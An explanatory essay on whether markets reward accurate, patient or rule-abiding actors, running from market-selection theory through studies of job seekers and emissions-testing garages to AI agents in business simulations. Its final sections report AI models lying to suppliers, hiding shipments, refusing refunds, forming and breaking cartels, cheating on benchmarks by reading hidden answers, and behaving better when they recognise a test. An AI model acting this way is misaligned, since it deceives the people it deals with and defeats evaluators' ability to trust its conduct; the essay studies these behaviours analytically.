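The odds in the coin game never change, but in a financial market they depend on what other investors buy. Blume and Easley (2008) describe a simple market of this kind in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $1 if it stays dry. The true chance of rain is 60% every day. Ann and Bob have $100 each and reinvest everything. Ann always puts 60% of her money into rain tickets and 40% into dry ones, while Bob splits his equally.

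Rain tickets then cost 55 cents and dry ones 45 cents. If it rains, Ann ends the day with $109 and Bob with $91. If it stays dry, she has $89 and he has $111. The ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's therefore rises by 20% on a rainy day and falls by 20% on a dry one, just as a Kelly bettor's wealth does in the coin game. Over many days, the ratio typically grows by about 2% a day, and after about 230 days Ann will typically have 99% of the money. By then a rain ticket will cost about 60 cents, which is the correct price.

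Ann is using another form of the Kelly rule. Putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails at even odds turns $100 into $120 or $80, the same as staking $20 on heads. Her rule maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth, yet it is simple enough to ignore prices completely. An investor who puts a different share, a, into rain tickets falls behind Ann at a daily rate of

0.6 × ln(0.6/a) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/(1 − a))

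This is 0.020 for Bob. For someone who puts 55% into rain tickets, it is only 0.005.

In 1992 Blume and Easley proved a general version of this result. If all investors save the same fraction of their wealth, the one whose rule gives the highest expected growth in market share eventually owns everything. An investor who knows the true probabilities and maximizes expected log wealth follows such a rule. Other rational investors can lose everything to someone whose rule no rational investor would choose.

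Suppose Bob owns almost the whole market, so that rain tickets cost 50 cents. A new investor arrives with a thousandth of the money. She knows that the chance of rain is 60% and wants to maximize her expected wealth, so she spends everything on rain tickets. The first dry day ruins her, almost certainly before she is rich enough to affect the price. Bob survives, even though he knows less than she does and never calculates anything.

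Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, further concludes from the 1992 result that if nobody maximizes expected log wealth, the investors with the most accurate predictions may not become the richest. Suppose an investor in the coin game maximizes the expected square root of her wealth, which makes her bolder than a Kelly bettor. If she knows that the chance of heads is 60%, she stakes 38% of her wealth, which then grows by only 0.1% a round. If she wrongly thinks the chance is 55%, she stakes 20% and her wealth grows by 2% a round.

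### When investors choose how much to save

Sandroni found that markets favor accurate predictions again once investors decide for themselves how much to save. For example, suppose the two bold investors now spend some of their wealth each round, and both value spending 2% less if it comes a round later. By Blume and Easley's formulas, the accurate investor spends 0.1% of her wealth each round because she knows how good the bet is. The mistaken investor thinks the bet is worse than it is and spends 3%. The accurate investor's wealth now holds steady, while the other's shrinks by 1% a round.

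Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that this holds much more widely. Their result requires complete markets, in which investors can bet on or insure against every possible event, and a limit on the economy's total output. In such markets, investors trade away wealth in futures they consider unlikely for more wealth in futures they consider likely. Over 300 days, 180 of them rainy, Ann's beliefs gave the actual sequence of weather 420 times the probability that Bob's did, so Bob had sold her most of his claims to wealth under that sequence.

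Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives under these conditions, but patience does. In the ticket market, an investor's survival depends on

ln(share of wealth saved) − distance of beliefs from the truth

where the distance is the rate at which Bob fell behind Ann. If Ann saves 95% of her wealth each day and Bob saves 98%, her score is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Bob will take over, and rain tickets will stay at the wrong price of 50 cents.

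The result also assumes that investors value their last few dollars so highly that they never risk losing everything. It therefore doesn't apply to someone who maximizes expected wealth and bets all her money on rain.

### Learning the probabilities

Real investors have to estimate probabilities from experience. Blume and Easley found that among equally patient Bayesian investors who consider the true model possible, the market favors those with fewer quantities to estimate. They all eventually learn the truth, but those with simpler models learn it faster. The wealth of an investor who estimates one quantity, relative to that of an investor who estimates two, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Unnecessary complexity can drive an investor out of the market even when she has unlimited data.

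*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesian investors with no-regret learners, which are algorithms that adjust to gains and losses without needing a model of the market. Over time, a no-regret learner's average growth rate approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The learner still loses all its market share to a Bayesian whose limited set of possible models includes the true one. But if the Bayesian's closest model is even slightly wrong, the no-regret learner drives the Bayesian out of the market.

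This can take a long time. An investor who is certain that the chance of rain is 59% when it is actually 60% could stay ahead of a good no-regret learner for more than 20,000 days. Easley and colleagues propose a compromise in which an investor follows the Bayesian strategy while simulating a no-regret learner, and switches to the learner's strategy if the Bayesian one falls too far behind.

### When investors can't bet against a mistake

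Accurate investors may lose wealth share to inaccurate ones if the market is incomplete. In an example by Blume and Easley, two equally patient investors can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One of them knows this, and the other always expects it to triple. Both save more when they expect higher returns, so the accurate investor saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. They earn the same return, but the optimist's wealth grows faster because more of it is invested. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls to about 16% after four periods and below 3% after nine.

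The accurate investor prefers to spend more now, so she isn't making a mistake by her own standards. If she could buy a security that paid only when the asset doubled, she could profit from the optimist's error. Blume and Easley show in a similar example that adding such securities reverses the result.

### Can mistaken investors survive?

An error can also help an investor who would otherwise be too cautious. Suppose a bettor in the coin game wants to minimize the expected value of 1/wealth. If she knows that the chance of heads is 60%, she stakes 10% of her wealth each round, and her wealth grows by 1.5% a round. If she mistakenly thinks the chance is 70%, she stakes 21%, and her wealth grows by 2% a round.

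In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) made a similar argument about "noise traders", who invest based on mistaken beliefs. In their model, traders who misjudge risk can earn higher expected returns than rational investors and even come to dominate the market, although they take excessive risks and spend more.

Blume and Easley object that the model fixes prices in advance. If noise traders took over, prices would reflect their beliefs, and accurate investors might profit by betting against them.

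They also reject the argument that noise traders can survive as a group because a lucky few get rich fast enough to make up for the others' losses. Suppose a million people stake everything on the coin in every round. After 20 rounds, about 37 of them have any money left, but the group has 38 times its starting wealth on average. After 40 rounds, the chance that even one person has any money left is about 1 in 750. The group's expected wealth keeps growing, but any finite group eventually loses everything.

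In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2004, published 2006), Kogan, Ross and colleagues let prices respond to trades and found that mistaken traders could still win. Two traders each start with half of the stock market and spend nothing until a distant final date. One knows the market's true growth rate and the other misjudges it. Suppose growth averages 5% a year with a standard deviation of 15%, and both traders want to minimize the expected value of 1/wealth. If the mistaken trader expects growth between 5% and 9.5%, she eventually gets almost all the wealth. Outside that range, she loses almost everything. When both traders instead maximize expected log wealth, a trader who makes any lasting error eventually loses almost everything.

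This result rests on different assumptions from those of Sandroni and the 2006 result of Blume and Easley, which it seems to contradict. Here output can grow without limit, and traders can't spend anything before the end, so a mistaken trader can't fall behind by saving too little. In *Market Selection* (2009), Kogan, Ross and colleagues later allowed spending along the way and found that accurate forecasters win if there is a limit on either total output or the traders' relative risk aversion, which measures how reluctant they are to risk a given percentage of their wealth. Without either limit, mistaken traders can survive.

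Traders can also influence prices after losing most of their money. In an example from the earlier paper, a stock will pay a dividend between $0 and $1, and a bond will pay exactly $1. If everyone is rational, the stock is worth 50 cents. Suppose instead that a trader with about 3% of the wealth insists on receiving 99% of the dividend if it is below one cent, and about one cent otherwise. The chance of a dividend that low is only 1 in 10,000, but it would leave everyone else with almost nothing. The other traders therefore want the bond much more, and the stock's price falls to about 25 cents. Even if the trader's wealth were close to zero, similar demands could halve the price.

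Prices don't necessarily become correct soon after mistaken traders disappear. In one of Kogan and colleagues' simulations, a pessimist's beliefs still affect the stock's risk and return long after her share of the wealth has shrunk close to zero.

### Which maximizer does the market favor?

The investor with the best prospects across these models is patient, knows the true probabilities, and maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. According to Blume and Easley, Sandroni found that markets favor such investors even when markets are incomplete. In complete markets with limited output, investors with other attitudes to risk can do as well if they are equally patient and accurate. Maximizing expected wealth is safe only while an investor's bets are small relative to her wealth.

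As with firms, anyone who follows Ann's rule and saves as much as she does will do equally well, whatever their motives. Blume and Easley describe related work by Rabah Amir, Igor Evstigneev and others, who found that dividing money among assets in proportion to their expected payoffs drives out other simple rules that ignore current prices. If one company will pay 60% of all dividends on average and another 40%, the rule puts 60% of the money into the first. The 1/N rule produces the same split only when every asset has the same expected payoff.

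An extremely cautious investor can also lose her place in the market. Scott Condie studied investors who don't trust any single set of probabilities and judge each portfolio by the worst set they consider plausible. If the economy as a whole carries no risk, such an investor can keep her wealth by refusing to gamble, but she has no effect on prices in the long run. If the economy is risky, investors with accurate beliefs earn a reward for bearing that risk, and she eventually disappears from the market.

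But an investor can lose market share without becoming poorer. If she lends $1 million safely and spends only the interest, she will own a shrinking share of a growing market but still have her $1 million.

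## Do people and firms lose money by keeping to norms or settling for enough?

Models of firms and investors show what modest aims or scruples could cost under given assumptions, and studies of real people and companies give some idea of the actual cost. Researchers have studied settling for enough mostly in job seekers and shoppers, and keeping to norms mostly in businesses that could gain by cheating. Neither kind of study can substitute for the other, because a graduate who accepts the first decent job may be no more honest than one who keeps looking.

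### Graduates who want the best job

*Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) proposed that people differ in how strongly they seek the best option, whereas Simon believed that everyone satisfices. Its 13-item questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I never settle for second best". The researchers gave it to 1,747 people, including students, nurses, train passengers and people waiting for jury duty. High scorers, called maximizers, tended to be less happy and less satisfied with life than low scorers, and more prone to regret and depression. Schwartz and colleagues explain that someone who wants the best option can't be sure of having it until she has checked all the others.

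*Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) examined whether maximizers do better financially by following students from 11 American colleges through their final year. In the fall, 548 students answered most of the questions on a maximization scale. By May, those in the top half of the scale, the maximizers, had accepted jobs paying $44,515 on average, 20% more than the $37,085 average for the bottom half, the satisficers. But the maximizers were less satisfied with their jobs, rating them 7.0 out of 9 compared with the satisficers' 7.6, and had felt worse throughout the search.

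The salary comparison covers only about 120 students, and the maximizers were more likely to be men and to have attended top universities. When the researchers held sex, age, university rank, major and grades constant, each extra point on the nine-point scale was associated with $2,630 more in salary. The average scores of the two halves were probably about 1.7 points apart, which would make the adjusted gap roughly $4,500, or 12%. Some of that gap could still reflect ambition or other traits that the study didn't measure.

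The maximizers did not get significantly more interviews or offers. They relied more on company rankings, career advisers, family and comparisons with classmates, and this accounted for part of their higher pay. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2007), in *Maximizers versus satisficers*, suggest that the maximizers may have focused on salary because it is easy to compare, and neglected other things that make a job satisfying. If so, they were maximizing a proxy, and the satisficers may have given up salary for something they valued more.

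Parker and colleagues' own results were less favorable to maximizers. They surveyed 360 adults in the Pittsburgh area, a much more varied group than the graduating students. People who scored high on maximizing did worse on tests of decision-making skill. They also reported more bad outcomes from a list of 41, which ranged from ruined laundry to bounced checks, foreclosure and a night in jail. Adjusting for education, social background and decision-making skill hardly changed the link with bad outcomes. But the survey can't show that maximizing caused those outcomes, because people who have had many setbacks may be more inclined to keep looking for something better.

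The two studies don't necessarily conflict. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) describes research by Evan Polman, who found that maximizers get more good outcomes and more bad ones. Someone who applies for twice as many jobs can expect more offers and more rejections.

### What the questionnaire measures

The questionnaire may also combine traits that have different effects. Its items cover high standards, wide searching and difficulty making decisions. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, wrote a nine-item scale that measures only the pursuit of the best option, and gave both questionnaires to students. Scores on the original correlated negatively with life satisfaction (−0.24), while scores on the new scale had almost no correlation with it (0.04). The new scale also better predicted how much effort students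 said they had put into past choices, such as finding an apartment. Students who scored high on it were still somewhat more prone to regret.

*Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures of the maximizing tendency* likewise links high standards to happiness and self-esteem, and it links wide searching and difficulty deciding to regret and procrastination. Cheek and Schwartz now define maximizing as aiming to choose the best option and searching through alternatives to find it. They treat difficulty and regret as possible causes or results of maximizing.

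The salary study used the original questionnaire, so its results don't show whether wanting the best job or searching more widely raised pay. A graduate with modest goals might earn as much as a maximizer if she used the same sources of information. One who wanted the highest salary but didn't search widely might earn no more than a satisficer.

### Sellers who choose their own profit targets

An experiment can measure people's aims more directly by asking them to name a target. In *Satisficing in sales competition* (2009), Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues had 128 German students play sellers in two-firm markets. In each of 24 rounds, a student chose how much to sell, predicted her rival's sales and named a profit that would satisfy her. She did this separately for weak, medium and strong demand. The researchers counted her as satisficing if her sales and her prediction implied a profit at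 least as high as her target.

Suppose demand is medium, so the price is 24 minus total sales, and a seller expects her rival to sell 8 units. Her best choice is also 8, for a profit of 64. If she aims for a profit of 50 and sells 6 units, she expects to make 60, so she counts as satisficing.

For the first 12 rounds, the software made students revise their answers until they met this condition. When they fell short, they usually lowered the target rather than look for a more profitable quantity. In the last 12 rounds they were free to ignore the condition, but more than 60% still met it in every round. Only about 3% chose the most profitable quantity given their predictions and also set their target at the full profit it would bring.

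There were too few optimizers to measure how much the satisficers lost to them. The payment rule also encouraged low targets. When the researchers paid a student according to her target, she received the target if her profit reached it and a smaller amount if it didn't, so a low target was safer. But in a related experiment with three sellers, where this motive was weaker, 77% of participants set at least one target below what they could expect to earn.

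Students also sold less than the predicted amount when demand was strong. Two profit maximizers would each sell 16 units and earn 256, while two sellers who stopped at 14 would each earn 280. As in the duopoly described earlier, selling less raises their profits only if both sellers do it.

### Garages that pass polluting cars

The economist Andrei Shleifer argued in 2004 that competition can spread conduct that people usually blame on greed. If one factory cuts costs by employing children, it can lower its prices, and competitors that refuse to employ children will lose sales. He was more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer people can better afford to act on their values.

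New York's emissions tests show how this can happen. The state licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the price, so garages can't compete on price but can attract customers by passing cars that should fail, for example by erasing the fault codes stored in a car's computer. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. After adjusting for location, mileage, and each car's model and age, it found that each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, that equals about one failure in 80 becoming a pass for each additional nearby station.

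Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had neighbors. This suggests that competition for customers raised pass rates at the other stations, rather than something else such as neighboring stations learning from each other. The effect was much larger, at 0.25 points per rival, for cars from model years 1996 to 2000, because the testing rules made it easier to hide their faults. It was close to zero for newer cars, and also for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. New stations responded most strongly, at 0.29 points per rival.

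An honest station can lose a lot of business. Bennett and colleagues found that failing a test made a car's owner 11% less likely to return the next year. They cite an estimate of $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing one popular car, about half of it gross profit. Suppose a station fails 100 cars whose owners would otherwise have come back and spent that much. It would lose 11 customers and about $12,100 a year in gross profit, or about $121 for each car it failed. The test costs at most about $27. Repairing the failed cars would recover some of the lost money. The researchers didn't observe profits, only pass rates, so they can't say how many honest stations closed.

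Competition can also lead other firms to behave better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study in which companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Companies that had committed misconduct later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only for those under competitive pressure. These results probably differ from those in emissions testing because drivers benefit from a false emissions result, while few customers benefit when a company's workers are injured.

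### Forty-five experiments on competition and morals

Competition might also make people less moral in general, even where cheating does not help them win. Earlier experiments gave conflicting answers, partly because each research team tested this differently. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore ran 45 experiments designed by different teams at the same time and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to them. In one, people earned £0.10 for each puzzle they reported solving. In the competitive version, they also got a £0.70 bonus if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. In another experiment, people competed at a dull task for a £10 prize and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

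On average, competition made behavior slightly less moral, by 0.09 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from a competitive group and one from a control group, the competitor would behave less morally about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The effect varied between designs by more than chance could explain. By the study's estimates, competition would improve behavior in roughly three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated highest showed no clear effect.

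In one of the 45 experiments, people who lost the first stage became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while winners did not change. The Conversation (2023) describes this result as exploratory and not yet replicated. If it is replicated, failing firms may be more likely to cheat than successful ones.

These experiments used small stakes and strangers, and nobody went out of business. Competition could still make an industry less honest without changing anyone's character, if honest firms close and dishonest ones grow.

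### Companies owned by foundations

Some companies have accepted lasting limits on what their owners can do. Foundations control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and many other Danish companies. The founders typically set up these foundations to own the business permanently and give some of its profits to charity. No private owner can take the profits or easily sell the company. Economists might expect such companies to be badly run, since nobody gets rich by supervising them closely.

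The economists Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in a 2004 study that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other listed companies. Thomsen and other co-authors later found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. This fits Dutta and Radner's model, in which firms that keep larger reserves outlast those that maximize dividends.

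But founders are more likely to give a company to a foundation if it is already doing well. Suppose 50 of 100 companies are strong, with a 50% chance of lasting another 40 years, and the other 50 are weak, with a 10% chance. If founders put 20 of the strong companies into foundations, half of those will survive, compared with a quarter of the remaining 80. Foundation-owned companies will look twice as durable even if the foundations make no difference. Takeovers can exaggerate the gap further, because a successful company that a rival buys may be counted as not surviving.

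These companies are also weak evidence about moral limits, because a charter may stop a foundation from selling the business, but it doesn't make the company's salespeople more honest. The Danish evidence mainly shows that a company can compete for decades without owners who try to get as much money out of it as possible.

### What sets the cost of norms

When customers can see how firms behave, an honest firm benefits only if those customers dislike the misconduct, as they did with the shopkeeper's mislabeled coats. Suppose instead that some customers want her to understate the price on the receipt so they can avoid import duty. If she refuses and a tenth of her customers go to a shop that will do it, her average earnings fall from $867 to $780 a winter. She would have kept more of their business if customers couldn't tell which shops would cheat for them.

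Repeat dealing can also encourage dishonesty. The same prospect of future business that led the shopkeeper to pay her tailor in full gives a mechanic at a testing station a reason to cheat for a driver who may come back for years. The people who breathe the exhaust aren't customers, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Repeat dealing therefore protects the people who trade with a firm but can harm everyone else.

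Keeping to norms is not always expensive for firms with many rivals. In Thanassoulis's (2022) model, markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. If firms specialize, an honest firm might keep the customers who want its specialty, even if a less scrupulous rival opens nearby.

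Enforcement makes following norms less costly because competitors profit less from breaking them. If a station gains $12,100 a year by cheating and would lose $200,000 if caught, cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds about 6% a year. In 2010 New York inspected its stations nearly 7,000 times and revoked or suspended 175 licenses, equal to about 1.5% of the stations in the study. The risk was presumably higher for stations that cheated, but the pass rates suggest it wasn't high enough to stop them all. The stricter testing rules for newer cars seem to have worked better. Once cheating became harder, having more rivals nearby hardly raised the pass rate, so an honest station had less to fear from them.

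## Do AI agents that break rules earn more?

The researchers who studied emissions tests could see how lenient each station was, but not how much it earned. When an AI model runs a simulated business, researchers can see both how it behaved and how much it earned, because they have its emails, notes and reasoning as well as its final balance. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has run dozens of them through such a simulation. Several models that lied or fixed prices did very well in 2026, but the highest earner as of September had never lied, according to Andon Labs.

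### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms after a deal, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

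The instructions give the model a maximizer's aim. Its primary goal is profit, and it is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, so every refund lowers its score. Sales depend on factors such as the weekday, season, weather and price. Andon Labs doesn't mention the machine's reputation, so refusing a refund may not reduce later sales.

A second version, the Arena, puts several models' machines at the same location. The models can email and trade with one another, but each is still scored on its own balance. According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work for the AI developer Anthropic, the instructions in one Arena test threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Such a threat makes relative profit matter, and in Schaffer's model a firm in that position can gain by hurting its rivals.

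Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

### Earnings beside conduct

The table shows average final balances from the solo game. The descriptions of conduct cover both versions of the game and come mainly from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models (including Opus and Fable), OpenAI makes GPT, and SpaceXAI makes Grok.

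| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deception and cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
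| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied about refunds, joined cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Some cartels, no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Lied to a supplier, started cartels |

Among the models with a dollar figure, the two with no recorded rule violations came first and last. But they belong to different generations, and the best balance on the leaderboard has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, two models released six months apart could easily differ by $5,000 even if they followed the rules equally well.

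Comparing models that were current at the same time gives mixed results. In the spring, Opus 4.7 earned 45% more than GPT-5.5, which behaved much better. In September, GPT-6 Astra earned more than three newer models that all lied. It earned only about 8% more than GPT-6 Sol, and a simulated year costs $810 in usage fees with Astra but $104 with Sol. After fees, Astra earned $14,705 and Sol earned $14,324.

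Comparing successive models from the same company makes rule-breaking look more profitable. Anthropic's Opus 5 joined cartels and earned $1,947 more than Opus 5.5, which did not. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, earned about 50% more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But new versions differ from old ones in many ways besides their willingness to break rules, so these comparisons can't isolate how rule-breaking affects earnings.

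### Skill or scruples?

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception seen in other recent Claude models, and fewer cartels. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than the previous Opus and Sonnet models, but it would be misleading to conclude from these two facts alone that honesty reduced its earnings.

Opus 4.8's business records suggest other causes, all of which an agent could fix without lying. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left the machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, it priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price when sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

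Bargaining is harder to classify. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of that difference may have come from false claims, and some from asking more often or comparing more suppliers.

Andon Labs also varied how much Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting. The model earned much more at the "High" setting than at "Max", though still less than Opus 4.7. At "Max" it produced about five times as much reasoning, which filled its working memory, so it had to replace its records with summaries more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it lost useful details as a result. A setting with no obvious connection to honesty therefore substantially changed the same model's earnings.

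Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, had a different problem because it recognized the test and recalled details of a paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt and treated customer complaints as exam questions. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item on the results, reports that Fable 5.2 came 12th with $9,628. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

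It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs blames only part of the poor result on this timidity. An agent that refuses a risky order because it expects a trick isn't following a moral norm, but comparing balances would not distinguish its lost profit from profit lost by following one.

### What one lie is worth

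Individual emails show how dishonesty might increase an agent's earnings. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda and asked for a lower price. When the supplier refused, Opus wrote to a competing supplier, falsely claiming that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

On 1,000 sodas, the new price would save $350. The lie may not have produced that saving, because the competitor might have offered $1.00 to a buyer who simply asked. To find out, researchers could copy the simulation just before the email, run it many times with an honest request and many times with a false one, and compare the prices.

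In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its last distributor's prices. It also described three weeks of business with that distributor as "months". GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had failed to charge for and sold stock it had promised to remove. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

These acts save money when nobody checks, but a buyer can also get low prices honestly. Andon Labs found that the best models work steadily throughout the year and get good purchase prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. GPT-6 Astra's balance suggests that an agent skilled enough at this doesn't need false quotes, at least in this simulation. How much more Astra could have earned by lying is unknown.

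### Cartels in the Arena

An agent can profit from lying to suppliers whatever its competitors do, but it profits from a price agreement only while the others keep to it. Suppose three vending machines with different owners stand side by side. A can of cola costs each owner $1, and customers buy 90 cans a day from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three owners charge $2.50, each sells 30 cans and earns $45 a day. An owner who quietly cuts the price to $2.40 sells all 90 and earns $126.

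If the others respond with a price war at $1.10, each owner earns $3 a day, $42 less than under the agreement. A week of undetected cheating gains the first owner $567, so two weeks of price war wipe out the gain.

In July three models played this kind of game for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of TechCrunch's coverage. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both undercut Kimi. Opus 5 also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

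Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished the July Arena with the highest average balance, $11,182. But this is exactly its average from the solo game, so the article seems to have confused the two tests. We therefore can't tell from this figure whether the model that broke the most agreements won.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier contest that produced a clear ranking. Fable 5 finished last across five Arena games with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations to join, while GPT-5.5 never accepted one.

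A model that refuses to join a cartel can profit by undercutting it. In the cola example, the third owner gets all the customers by charging $2.40 while the other two hold their price at $2.50. GPT-5.5's result therefore suggests that an agent can refuse to collude without earning less than competitors that collude, not that three honest competitors would earn more than three colluding ones.

To get more data on collusion, Andon Labs ran 24 games of other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Part of the difference may also be due to Fable 5 communicating more in general, since it sent about six times as many emails to other agents.

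No cartels formed in the September games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and Andon Labs found no collusion by GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok. All three earned less than they had alone because they had to share customers, and GPT-6 Sol's balance fell the most, by 27%.

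An agent that refuses to collude may not be following a norm. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to be concerned about possible punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often cited ethics. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model decides what to refuse by how easily others could detect an act, not by how much harm it does. If so, it follows rules out of self-interest, like the shopkeeper who pays her tailor only while she needs his future business.

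### Fifteen real businesses

Simulated suppliers and customers may respond to dishonesty differently from real ones. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) instead has AI models think up businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. The 15 businesses sold products and services including portraits, funeral programs and translation. As of December 2026, all had lost money.

The losses ranged from $18 to $503 and totaled $2,742, so an agent with a rule against spending any money would have done better than all of these agents. Ten businesses had made no sales, including Exhibit Volume, which had the smallest loss. The other five had made 12 sales between them.

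This shows that a balance in Vending-Bench is a poor forecast of real earnings, because a vending machine on a busy street already has a product that people want, while these agents had to find one. It isn't evidence about norms, since an agent that can't find customers has few chances to cheat them.

### The same model, with and without cheating

Comparing each model with itself removes some of the differences in skill between models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden code. A model could cheat by searching for a published solution or reading the code from the test's own files. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating.

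If a client paid a fixed fee for each pass and never checked how the agent got it, cheating would have raised the models' income by up to 59%. The true gain would probably be lower, because the models could have passed some of those tasks honestly in the time they spent cheating. If the client checked and refused to pay for cheated passes, cheating would earn nothing.

Under the study's strictest instructions, which listed forbidden acts and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four, the instructions increased cheating. So telling an agent to follow a norm doesn't reliably produce a norm-bound agent for comparison.

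A model may also behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they are a reason to doubt that a model's conduct in a recognizable test predicts its conduct in a real business.

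Training can change a model's behavior more lastingly than a prompt can. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Other AI models played the audience and chose between competing texts, and the training reinforced the texts they chose.

In one setup, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. Social media engagement rose by 7.5%, while disinformation almost tripled. Deception and disinformation increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

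These percentages compare each trained model with its own earlier version, so differences between companies' models can't explain them. But they don't show that deception caused the gains. Training may also have made the messages clearer and livelier, and that may be what raised sales. A stronger test would train a second copy of each model to win while penalizing false statements, then compare the two copies' sales. The difference would be close to the cost of norms as defined at the start, at least for audiences that can't check what they read.

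### When the rules of the game change

Whether an agent gains by cheating depends on what happens afterward, which researchers can vary in a simulation. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against tit for tat and other classic rules. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Strategies with higher scores got more copies in the next generation.

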